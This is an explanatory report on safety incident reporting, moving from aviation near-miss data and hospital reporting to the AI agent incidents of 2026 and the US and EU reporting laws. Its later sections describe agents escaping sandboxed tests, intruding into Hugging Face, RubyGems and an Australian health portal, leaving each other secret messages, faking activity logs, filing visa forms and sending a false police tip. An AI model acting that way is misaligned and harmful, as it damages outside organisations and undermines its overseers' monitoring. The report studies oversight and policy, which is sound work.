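| Radar: within 500 feet, on two helicopter routes | Jan 2018–Feb 2025 | 5.6 a month on average | FAA |
| Radar: within 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | Oct 2021–Dec 2024 | 15,214 encounters | FAA, ASIAS |

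Many of the 15,214 encounters were probably routine. A pilot who can see another aircraft may agree to keep clear of it, and the radar counts don't show which encounters involved such an agreement. Only 85 of the encounters were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. Encounters within 500 feet are more worrying. There were about 67 of these a year, compared with about 18 voluntary reports a year from pilots. Even if all of those reports described encounters within 500 feet, pilots would have left nearly three-quarters of such encounters unreported. The comparison is rough because the periods and definitions differ.

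### Who could have seen the pattern

Military flights made up 79% of the helicopter traffic on the routes near the airport, but the Army knew the least about the danger. It didn't take part in ASIAS or analyse its helicopters' flight data for safety. Until shortly before the accident, the brigade responsible for the helicopter had one full-time safety manager for five battalions, and he could spend only half his time on flight safety.

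PSA Airlines, which operated the jet, could see its own pilots' reports and the instructions that its onboard collision-avoidance systems had given. But those systems don't give instructions to climb or descend when a landing aircraft is below 900 feet, because there would be too many false alarms. They can still warn of nearby traffic below that height, and the jet's system did so about 20 seconds before the collision. However, about half of the commercial aircraft using the airport weren't set up to record such warnings for later analysis. The airport had 13.9 instructions to climb or descend per 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationally, so it looked safer than average by that measure.

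The FAA had access to almost everything except the Army's records. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, NTSB chair Homendy (2026) told a congressional committee that an FAA computer system had flagged 874 potentially risky encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA staff reviewed them and classified none as a near midair collision. They mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, and they didn't normally look for voluntary reports about the same event. Two aircraft can pass dangerously close without anyone breaking a rule, so reviewers looking for violations could correctly find none and still miss the danger.

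In 2022, the FAA also introduced a process for finding patterns across encounters, but it suspended the process after three months to revise it and had still not adopted it nationwide when the NTSB finished its report. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026) reports that the FAA's figures were hard to combine because early and later estimates of how often aircraft came close to each other conflicted, and there was no standard definition of a close encounter.

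### The warning from the control tower

Some of the airport's own controllers did find the pattern. After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, a working group of tower controllers proposed moving or eliminating that section of Route 4, and repeated the proposal in later years. Members told investigators that they got little explanation of why senior managers hadn't adopted it.

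The group also asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused because it used that term only for dangers on the ground and the chart's specification didn't include it. FAA rules required an annual review of the helicopter routes, which could have revealed the problem, but the agency couldn't produce any record of these reviews for Washington.

The warnings are easier to see now than they were before the collision. Helicopter close calls made up about one in 190 of the pilots' reports and one in 1,900 of the controllers' mandatory reports, so an analyst could easily have overlooked them. The managers who received the controllers' proposals had less excuse, because the controllers had already identified the place and the danger. The managers did face a real difficulty, since police and medical helicopters needed another way through the area, but the FAA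 removed the section of Route 4 from its charts on 14 March 2025, just over six weeks after the collision.

### What the investigators recommended

The NTSB made 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA. In letters sent that February, the NTSB (2026) asked the FAA to define a close encounter objectively, publish a database of where such encounters happen, and tell the people involved in a near midair collision promptly, while data about the event still exist.

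Prompt notification matters because a helicopter crew may never learn that it set off an alarm in another cockpit. When analysts later studied 366 such alarms near the airport, they could confidently identify the other aircraft in only 123 cases. Homendy reported that one helicopter operator changed its procedures after learning that its aircraft had triggered alarms.

The NTSB asked the Army to monitor its helicopters' flight data and to survey its pilots about why they don't file reports. The monitoring could reveal a danger even if pilots didn't report it. Radar data showed that 49% of helicopter flights had exceeded the altitude limit at least once on the section of Route 4 that included the collision site.

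The NTSB can't order anyone to follow its recommendations, but it publishes them and rates the responses. For example, it judged that the FAA's closure of Route 4 went further than the NTSB had asked. These ratings make inaction visible but don't prevent it. The NTSB found that the FAA's failure to carry out earlier recommendations, including one about equipment that shows pilots the position of nearby aircraft, contributed to the collision.

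### From report to change in US hospitals

Hospitals also fail to investigate many of the events reported to them. In the federal audit of patient harm, hospitals had captured 94 harm events, and the auditors had enough information about 48 of them to tell what happened next. Hospitals investigated 17 of the 48 (35%), and 11 of those investigations led to a change, according to Fierce Healthcare.

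If the other 46 captured events went the same way, about 8% of the harm that the auditors asked about led to any change (94/266 × 11/48). The sample is small, so allowing for chance alone, the true share of captured events that led to a change could be anywhere from about 12% to 37%, compared with the observed 23%.

Hospitals said they hadn't investigated some events because nobody could have prevented them, because staff had already found and fixed the cause, or because the harm was a known complication. Skipping an investigation for the second reason can be a sensible way to save time. The third reason is riskier, because a known complication can still happen too often. If a surgical team expects two serious bleeds a year and has ten, each is still a "known complication", and only someone who compares the cases will notice the problem.

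Hospitals' changes included training staff and monitoring patients more closely. Lean Blog's *Hospitals Still Miss Half of Patient Harm Events* criticises such responses for treating the individual as the problem, and describes a laboratory that lost three specimens in one day. The first analysis concluded that a technologist needed retraining. The laboratory's director looked further and found three problems that retraining would not have fixed: too few staff, an artificial deadline and no agreed way for the team to tell others it was short-handed.

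The auditors had similar trouble getting others to act on their findings. They recommended that the Medicare agency have its hospital inspectors prioritize a rule requiring hospitals to work on quality and safety. HHS OIG closed that recommendation in November 2025, although the agency had not carried it out. It listed the other three recommendations as open, with progress updates due from October 2026.

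### Three million reports a year in England

Staff in England's National Health Service (NHS) report patient safety incidents, mostly voluntarily, to a national database. It received 829,985 incidents in the last three months of 2025 (NHS England, *Quarter 3 2025/26 (October, November, December 2025)*, 2026) and 804,069 in the next three (NHS England, *Quarter 4 2025/26 (January, February, March 2026)*, 2026), a rate of about 3.3 million a year. The median delay between an incident and its entry in the database is now less than a day, down from 20 days under the previous system.

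A national team of clinicians reviews around 32,000 records a year for new dangers that need national action, according to NHS England's *Reviewing patient safety events and developing advice and guidance*. That is about 1% of the current volume. The share is inexact because the 32,000 figure dates from the changeover between databases and includes records from other sources.

The team selects many of these records because the patient died or suffered severe harm. The database received 15,456 reports of such incidents in the six months to March 2026, or about 31,000 a year. Reviewing all of them would use nearly all of the team's 32,000 reviews. The database also receives about 1.9 million reports a year of incidents that caused no physical harm, including near misses. Sorting reports by actual harm is quick, but it leaves little time to review the events that could give a warning before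 anyone gets hurt.

Hospitals and other local providers also study their own incidents. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Review of patient safety across the health and care landscape* (2025) estimates that NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals, carry out up to 3,000 full investigations and about 15,000 shorter reviews a year. Together these would cover about one in 180 of the incidents in the national database. A low share isn't necessarily bad, since trusts may learn nothing new from investigating the same kind of fall many times.

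More investigations would also produce more recommendations, and the NHS already struggles with those it has. One public inquiry counted over 1,400 relevant recommendations from 30 earlier inquiries, and reviews of maternity care produced more than 450 in five years. The vast majority came without an estimate of what they would cost or achieve, so managers had little basis for deciding which to carry out first. Hospitals also move clinicians away from patients and into supervisory jobs to make sure that others follow the recommendations. *National State of Patient Safety 2024*, from Imperial College London, also found evidence that the NHS can't keep pace with recommendations.

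### Why report counts are not accident rates

A large number of reports doesn't mean that a hospital or an airport is dangerous. The number depends on two things:

reports = incidents × capture rate

If incidents fall by 20% while the share reported rises from 10% to 15%, the number of reports rises by 20% (0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2). A newspaper could call this a safety crisis, even though patients are safer and staff are more open. If managers then press staff to lower the number, the easiest way is to report less, as happened under Network Rail's injury targets.

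NHS England warns that a high recording rate may reflect an open culture and a low one may reflect missing reports. In early 2026, rates at general hospital trusts ranged from 9 to 124 incidents per 1,000 days patients spent in hospital. A 14-fold difference in safety is hard to believe, even though some trusts treat sicker patients than others. Low counts are also poor evidence that family doctors rarely make mistakes. Their practices recorded only 1,554 of the 804,069 incidents that quarter, and 91% of practices recorded none.

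Dividing the number of reports by the amount of activity, such as flights or days in hospital, corrects for size but not for the share of incidents that get reported. Automatic recording avoids that problem, but its counts can also be misleading. For example, the count of collision-avoidance instructions near the Washington airport left out landing aircraft below 900 feet.

### When reporters hear nothing back

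People who see no result from their reports may stop filing them. Lean Blog describes research by Ethan Burris of the University of Texas at Austin, who distinguishes between employees who stay silent out of fear and those who think speaking up is futile. Confidentiality can reduce fear, but it doesn't give a nurse a reason to report a faulty pump again after three reports have brought no result.

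In an invented example, 1,000 employees each file one report a year, and the safety office has time to act on 100 reports and tell those employees what it did. Each year, 30% of the employees who hear nothing stop reporting. The office receives 730 reports in the second year, 541 in the third and 409 in the fourth. If nothing else changes, the number keeps falling towards the 100 that the office can answer. By then, managers may see it as a success that every report gets a reply, and mistake the 90% drop in reports for a drop in incidents.

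Real systems don't always decline like this, so futility is only one of several reasons people don't report. The number of incidents recorded in England has risen year after year, even though the national team reads few of them. Local managers may give staff the feedback that the national team can't, and some staff report out of duty or habit. Controllers at the Washington tower kept filing about 40 voluntary reports a year while senior managers turned down their colleagues' proposals.

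### What language models can do

Language models can read millions of reports, which no safety office has the staff to do. The FAA used an AI model to sort reports about helicopter close calls near Reagan airport into themes. It picked out the complexity of the airspace, communication failures, evasive manoeuvres and approaches to runway 33, the runway involved in the accident.

NTSB staff read 13 ASRS reports themselves and found some of the same themes as the model. They also noticed helicopters flying above their height limits and controllers doing two jobs at once, both of which featured in the accident. The comparison isn't a fair test of the model, because the two sets of reports were different and the investigators already knew about the accident. It shows that a model can usefully summarise reports on a known danger, but finding that danger among thousands of unrelated reports is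 harder.

How well a model does that depends on its error rates and on how rare the important reports are. Suppose a model catches 90% of reports about helicopter close calls and wrongly flags 1% of all others. Among the controllers' 172,518 mandatory reports, it would find 81 of the 90 close calls and raise about 1,720 false alarms. About one flagged report in 22 would be relevant, but a small team could read all 1,800 in a few weeks. With England's 3.3 million incidents a year, the same 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 33,000 false alarms, enough to occupy the whole national team.

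Missed reports are harder to detect than false alarms, because nobody reads the reports the model discards. If staff read 300 discarded reports at random and found no close calls, then by the rule of three, up to 1% of the discards, or about 1,700 reports, could still describe close calls. To show that the model had missed fewer than ten, staff would have to read about 51,000 discarded reports without finding one. Testing the model on reports that experts have already sorted takes less work, but it reveals little about new kinds of danger.

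A model also can't make anyone act on what it finds. Better sorting might have alerted the FAA's analysts to the danger on Route 4, but the controllers' working group had been describing that danger to the agency for years.

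## AI reporting laws tested on the incidents of 2026

On 1 January 2026 California began requiring developers of the most capable AI models to report certain incidents. A similar duty had applied in the European Union since August 2025. During 2026 the public learned that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had repeatedly broken into or misused other organisations' systems. None of these cases clearly met California's definition of a reportable incident, and a state official said the most serious one did not.

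Most of the cases involved agents, AI models that work through a task on their own using tools such as a web browser. Their developers were usually training or testing them at the time, so no customer was there to notice when something went wrong.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could carry out cyberattacks, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. One model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in a version with more safeguards. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research prototype that OpenAI did not plan to release. According to a technical report by OpenAI, agents running on these models got out of the environment and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents had inferred that Hugging Face might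 hold the answers to their test. About 700 agents took part, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and shut it down without help, KQED reports. It announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data were safe. On 19 July, a security alert inside OpenAI started the investigation that connected the two events. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July. It told the public on 21 July, calling the case "an unprecedented cyber incident" (OpenAI, 2026).

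The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's server processes, downloaded four private code repositories and copied a few rows from a private dataset into a public one. They also used accounts at several other online services. Nobody was hurt, and the known financial loss was small.

OpenAI had several earlier warnings. In May, agents in training had started leaving messages for each other on an internal software service, and some had reached the internet without permission. An internal team saw signs of both around 26 May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced it to agents in a cyberattack test but let the test continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). After another alert on 5 July, staff found that agents had taken control of the internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed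 the weakness it had found and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet the next day.

The events of late June and early July were near misses, in which agents broke through internal controls, apparently without harming an outside company. People at OpenAI noticed the events, but according to the technical report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages to each other. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

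### What Anthropic found in its own records

Anthropic began searching the transcripts of its cybersecurity tests in July. On 30 July it disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during these tests, because a configuration error had left supposedly isolated environments connected to the internet (Help Net Security, *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026). Three companies were affected. Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September, then widened the search to other kinds of test and published a group of milder cases on 9 October.

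These included 20 applications for US visas. *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (PJ Media, 2026) cites a State Department official who said that a Claude model submitted 19 of them in August 2025 and one in May 2026. Anthropic described a similar case in which a model could not use a practice copy of a government form and submitted the real one instead. *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* (NDTV Profit) reports that the department never processed the visa applications because they were all incomplete. Anthropic told officials about them on 8 October, about 14 months after the first 19 were submitted.

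On 18 July another Claude model sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. A spam filter caught it before it reached investigators. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* quotes the police department calling the delay "unacceptable".

Anthropic also told Georgia's secretary of state that Claude had got around a paywall to collect vote totals. Claude had not obtained any individual voter's record. The public learned of the incident about three weeks later, from Anthropic and the news site Axios. Federal officials had urged the state to disclose it, but the state had not, according to The New Republic's *Claude Spontaneously Accesses Key Swing State’s Voter Data*.

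Like an airline's flight recorders, an AI developer's test transcripts preserve events that nobody reported. Without them, Anthropic could hardly have found forms that a model had submitted a year earlier. But developers own their transcripts, so Anthropic decided which ones to search and what to publish. It withheld the names of most of the organisations involved, in some cases at their request.

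### RubyGems and the Australian health portal

RubyGems is a public library of software packages for the programming language Ruby. On 11 May AI agents began flooding it with new packages, and a member of its security team announced "a major malicious attack" the next day. The team closed sign-ups for four days and removed more than 500 packages, but the agents published another 88 by 18 June, according to Punto Informatico's *Agenti di OpenAI hanno attaccato RubyGems a maggio*. The agents also tried to steal users' access keys, but Ruby Central, the non-profit that runs the library, said they failed.

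RubyGems therefore knew about the attack almost at once but didn't know that an AI developer was responsible. The Nightingale Collective, a non-profit research group, worked this out and published its findings on 11 September. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* describes the group's two main clues. Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their name or author field, and the agents had gone after files much like those in an earlier case on a German wiki, which OpenAI had confirmed was its doing. OpenAI then confirmed the RubyGems case too, saying that its agents had been doing benign tasks and retrieving public information.

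The researchers understood from people in the RubyGems community that OpenAI had never told them it was responsible. If this is true, Willison (2026) sees two possibilities in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*. Either OpenAI could not find the attack in its own logs, even after two similar cases, or it knew about the attack and kept quiet. The first is at least plausible, given how many records OpenAI had to search.

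In the Australian case, the victim did not notice the breach. Early on 19 June, local time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved non-public files and wrote a small test file to the server. The portal held only aggregated data, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia says OpenAI agent breached Medicare health data portal*. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that three other government health and crime-statistics services may also have been affected.

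Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament to reconstruct how the breach was reported. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff opened the email about 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard of the breach nine days after the email arrived, and the public heard after about two weeks.

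### How much a deadline could have changed

| Case | Who noticed the event first | Time until the developer told the affected organisation | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 visa forms, August 2025 | Anthropic | About 14 months | Incomplete forms, never processed |
| One visa form, May 2026 | Anthropic | About 5 months | Incomplete form, never processed |
| RubyGems, May 2026 | RubyGems | Reportedly not before outsiders named OpenAI, after 4 months | Sign-ups closed for 4 days |
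| Australian portal, June 2026 | OpenAI | 83 days | Non-public files read |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hugging Face | 9 days | Servers compromised, private code copied |
| False police tip, July 2026 | Anthropic | 81 days | None, as a spam filter stopped it |

A reporting deadline normally starts when the company discovers the event, so it can't shorten the time before that. In the Australian case, 54 of the 83 days passed before OpenAI recorded the breach, and another 29 before it sent the email. A 15-day deadline for telling the agency would have cut the total to 69 days, and a 72-hour deadline would have cut it to 57. In Philadelphia, 72 of the 81 days passed before Anthropic found the tip. The company then took nine days to tell the police, so a 15-day deadline would have changed nothing.

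Both companies could have saved more time by searching their records sooner. A deadline that starts at discovery gives them no reason to search quickly and may reward a slow search.

A duty to report near misses might have helped in the Hugging Face case, depending on the deadline. If OpenAI had been required to report the activity behind the 27 June alert within 15 days, the deadline would have expired on 12 July, in the middle of the intrusion. A 72-hour deadline would have expired on 30 June, early enough to prevent the intrusion, but only if the recipient had understood the report and persuaded OpenAI to stop the test.

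### What the state laws require

California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. It applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). A developer with annual revenue above $500 million that fails to report can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

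Frontier developers must report every "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The statute, as published by Counsel Stack, defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
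- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

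AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must also come from certain kinds of conduct, such as a model evading the control of its developer or user.

The first three categories require harm that has already happened, so a near miss can qualify only under the fourth. The second could in principle cover purely financial damage, but only on an enormous scale. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to report the theft under the first category until somebody was hurt.

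A report can be very short. Under the reporting section, also on Counsel Stack, it must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The law doesn't require the developer to tell the victim, so even if the Australian breach had qualified, OpenAI could have complied by notifying only an office in California.

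The public can also submit reports through the state's portal, which Cal OES describes in *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. This could help when a victim knows more than the developer, but only if the victim knows that an AI model was responsible, which RubyGems didn't learn until September.

These reports are all exempt from public-records requests, so outsiders can't easily tell whether developers comply. At a hearing on 10 August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without naming the companies. A summary with no incidents could mean that none happened, that none met the definition or that nobody reported them.

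California's SB 53 inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline. That law and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident in the same way as California, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). An incident outside California's definition is therefore outside all three laws, and New York's shorter deadline doesn't widen the range of incidents covered.

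### Did the Hugging Face case meet the state definition?

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the Hugging Face intrusion "did not meet the threshold". The first three categories clearly didn't apply, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. It is less clear whether the fourth applied.

In July, Arnold and Llerena went through its wording. The models might have deceived OpenAI, since they got around its restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen answers. But they might have used every means available without hiding anything, and the public accounts at the time didn't show which. The exclusion for evaluations probably didn't apply, because the attack on a real company was not part of the controlled test OpenAI had designed to bring out hacking skills. Arnold and Llerena thought the last condition,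 materially increased catastrophic risk, would be the hardest to meet, because an intrusion with limited financial harm is far less severe than mass casualties.

The evidence of deception grew stronger after the hearing. In late August, METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI risks, published an investigation they had conducted with OpenAI's permission. According to Mission Local, the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking logs looks much more like an attempt to subvert monitoring than leaving the test environment does.

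The state's answer and the opposite one are both defensible under the wording of the catastrophic-risk condition. OpenAI's technical report describes the intrusion as the first known case in which a group of AI agents attacked without authorisation, and as evidence of a "critical shift in the security landscape". That description is hard to square with the view that the event revealed no material increase in risk. But if every large advance in hacking ability counts, the condition excludes very little.

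The developer has to make this judgement first, usually with incomplete information. Arnold and Llerena point out that the law requires the developer to assess the risk before it knows whether to report, even though the report is supposed to produce the information needed for that assessment. The utility with an unknown account on its billing server faced a similar problem under the proposed US cyber rule.

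The METR and Redwood investigation also shows how much outsiders depend on a developer's consent when there is no duty to report. It covered only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had seen irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how the company responded. California's attorney general has since announced a separate investigation.

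The RubyGems and Australian cases fit the fourth category less closely, because it covers only deception of the developer. An agent's break-in to a government's computers could fall outside it if the agent did not deceive its developer.

### What the EU requires

The EU AI Act has two reporting duties. Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Providers must normally report a serious incident to national authorities within 15 days of becoming aware of it, within 10 days if someone has died, and within two days if it has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. Article 73 doesn't apply to the 2026 incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents, because neither company was supplying a high-risk system at the time.

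Article 55 is more relevant. It covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable ones. Their providers must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. The duty has applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. Fines can now reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

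Under the Act, a serious incident is a malfunction or other incident that directly or indirectly leads to:

- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The word "indirectly" can make this definition broader than California's. The Commission's September 2025 draft guidelines on Article 73 give the example of a doctor who harms a patient after relying on an AI system's faulty analysis. But the harm still has to occur, so a near miss falls outside the definition.

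The Act's list of serious incidents doesn't include breaking into a company's servers. For the Hugging Face case to qualify, a lawyer would have to argue that the intrusion seriously harmed property, or perhaps that the private data the agents copied included personal information and so involved a fundamental right. The Commission's voluntary Code of Practice supports a broader reading. It sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, and so treats them as serious incidents.

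It is also unclear which models the duty covers. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion was a prototype that OpenAI never put on the market. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on the market, was also involved, so OpenAI would have struggled to argue that the Act did not apply. That argument would be easier to make if an intrusion involved only an unreleased model.

Lawyers and compliance specialists disagree about what the EU AI Act required OpenAI to report. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face intrusion but that similar incidents in future may not have to be reported. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the Act required a report OpenAI had filed.

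OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their July disclosures before making them public, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. The article describes both briefings as voluntary, and such briefings are not necessarily formal reports. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI made no formal report about RubyGems, although the AI Office knew of the case and was in contact with the company (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Euractiv adds that the Act doesn't make clear how serious an incident has to be to require a report.

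The Commission can question developers without waiting for an incident report. On 29 August it sent developers its first formal requests for information, some of them about safety and security, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Providers can be fined for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

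Victims have less access to complaint channels. The Commission's public complaints tool excludes the duties in Articles 53 to 55, so RubyGems could not have used it to complain that OpenAI had failed to report. Only companies that build products on the developer's model can use the separate channel for such complaints. The developer's employees can report anonymously through a whistleblower tool.

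### The definitions applied

The table applies the state and EU definitions to what is publicly known about each case. The results in the state column are the same under California, New York and Illinois law, though only California's law covers the dates of the incidents.

| Case | California's law in force? | Critical safety incident? | Serious incident in the EU? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 visa forms, August 2025 | No | No | No |
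| One visa form, May 2026 | Yes | No | No |
| RubyGems, May 2026 | Yes | No | Unclear; OpenAI filed no formal report |
| Australian portal, June 2026 | Yes | No | Doubtful; no lasting damage, and outside the EU |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Yes | Arguable; California said no | Contested; OpenAI told the Commission |
| Three companies, disclosed by Anthropic in July 2026 | For any breach in 2026 | No | Contested; Anthropic told the Commission |
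| False police tip, July 2026 | Yes | No | No |

The dates matter little, because only the first 19 visa forms clearly came before California's law, and the law would not have covered them anyway. The "no" entries could change if new facts emerged, for example that the agents at RubyGems had also hidden their activity from OpenAI. Even then, the developer would have to show, or the state would have to argue, that the event demonstrated a higher risk of catastrophe.

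### The case for a narrow threshold

California officials don't regard these results as a failure. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The law is meant to warn the state about catastrophes, and an unprocessed visa form has little to do with them. The governor's office added that the law was designed to be updated as threats change.

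A broad reporting duty could produce more reports than a small office can handle. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs. Suppose, for illustration, that in one run per million an agent did something on an outside website that its developer hadn't intended. Two billion runs would produce 2,000 reports, most of them about minor errors such as filling in the wrong form. At 50 hours each, as in the earlier example, investigating them all would occupy about 59 people full-time for a year.

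Broad reporting duties can also discourage testing. OpenAI was testing how dangerous its models were, with some safeguards switched off to make the result realistic. A developer that never ran such tests would have had nothing to report. If reporting brings investigations and bad publicity, careful companies could look worse than careless ones, as the honest contractors did at Network Rail. Developers also have legitimate secrets to protect, and filing a report during an attack takes staff away from stopping it.

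These are good reasons to limit what developers must report, but they don't justify a threshold as high as California's. A rule covering only break-ins to another organisation's systems would have excluded the visa forms and the police tip. By mid-September the Wall Street Journal had counted seven attacks involving OpenAI's agents, and Anthropic had disclosed four break-ins. An official could read 11 short reports in a morning. Developers have surely missed some cases, but even ten times as many reports would be manageable.

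Arnold and Llerena suggest ways to meet the other objections. A developer could send a brief notice during an emergency and the details afterwards, or report less urgent events periodically. Companies could also submit some information in anonymous or aggregated form. Minimum testing requirements would stop a company from avoiding reports by not looking for problems. OpenAI itself has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026).

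The public learned of all these events without the law, which is another argument made in its defence, but the disclosures depended on circumstances that may not recur. Hugging Face had already announced the attack when OpenAI realised its part in it, and outside researchers identified OpenAI's agents at RubyGems partly because the agents had left the company's initials in the package names. Voluntary disclosure also draws scrutiny to the companies that disclose most, so a competitor that searched its records less thoroughly, or published less of what it found, would have faced less scrutiny.

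A broader law might have covered more of the incidents without preventing any of them. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier, stricter bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered the Hugging Face case. But the people at OpenAI who saw the warning signs in June were closer to the problem than any state official, and they let the test continue.

### Databases built from news reports

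Because there are so few mandatory reports, researchers often use public databases to count AI incidents. Editors compile the AI Incident Database largely from news coverage, and the OECD's monitor uses software to find incidents in news articles. These databases cover many companies and countries and don't depend on a developer's willingness to report. But they can include only what journalists have found out, and the cases of 2026 show that this leaves out a lot.

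RubyGems disclosed the attack in May, when it looked like the work of human criminals, so a database of AI incidents would have had no reason to include it until September. News searches could not have found the Australian breach before September or the visa forms before October, because nobody outside the companies knew about them.

These delays can create a false trend. All six cases in the table of delays had happened by 18 July, but five became public, or became known as AI incidents, in September and October. A chart based on publication dates would therefore show a surge in AI incidents in the autumn, because many more people were looking for them after Hugging Face had made the subject urgent.

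News reports can also get basic facts wrong. PJ Media, citing a State Department official, dates the 19 visa forms to August 2025. HuffPost's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* dates them to August 2026. The 2025 date is more likely because it comes from the department that received the forms. A database that used the 2026 date would place the forms after California's law took effect and imply that Anthropic was still running such tests with internet access a month after disclosing the first break-ins.

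Incidents are also hard to count. Anthropic's October report could be one entry, one for each of its four types of behaviour, or one for each form that a model submitted. Headlines don't help much, since the same report appeared under titles about a rogue AI that lied to the police and about a model that bypassed site limits. Severity is just as hard to judge from headlines. A reader who saw only the one about Georgia's "voter data" might think Claude had read individual voters' records, when it had collected totals.

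Near misses are the least likely events to appear in news-based databases. The false murder tip ended up in a spam folder and became known only because Anthropic searched its own transcripts. Comparing two such databases, as researchers did with registers of ship accidents, wouldn't show how many near misses are missing, because both rely on much the same journalists.

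## Designs for an AI reporting system that catches severe events

On 18 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26. It asked state agencies how to strengthen the state's AI safety laws, including by making loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face intrusion reportable, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists the proposals in the agencies' November report, including wider incident reporting, a 48-hour deadline instead of 15 days, and state power to shut down a dangerous model. The proposals are not yet binding. Legislators can introduce bills when they return on 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to put "full incident reporting" into law.

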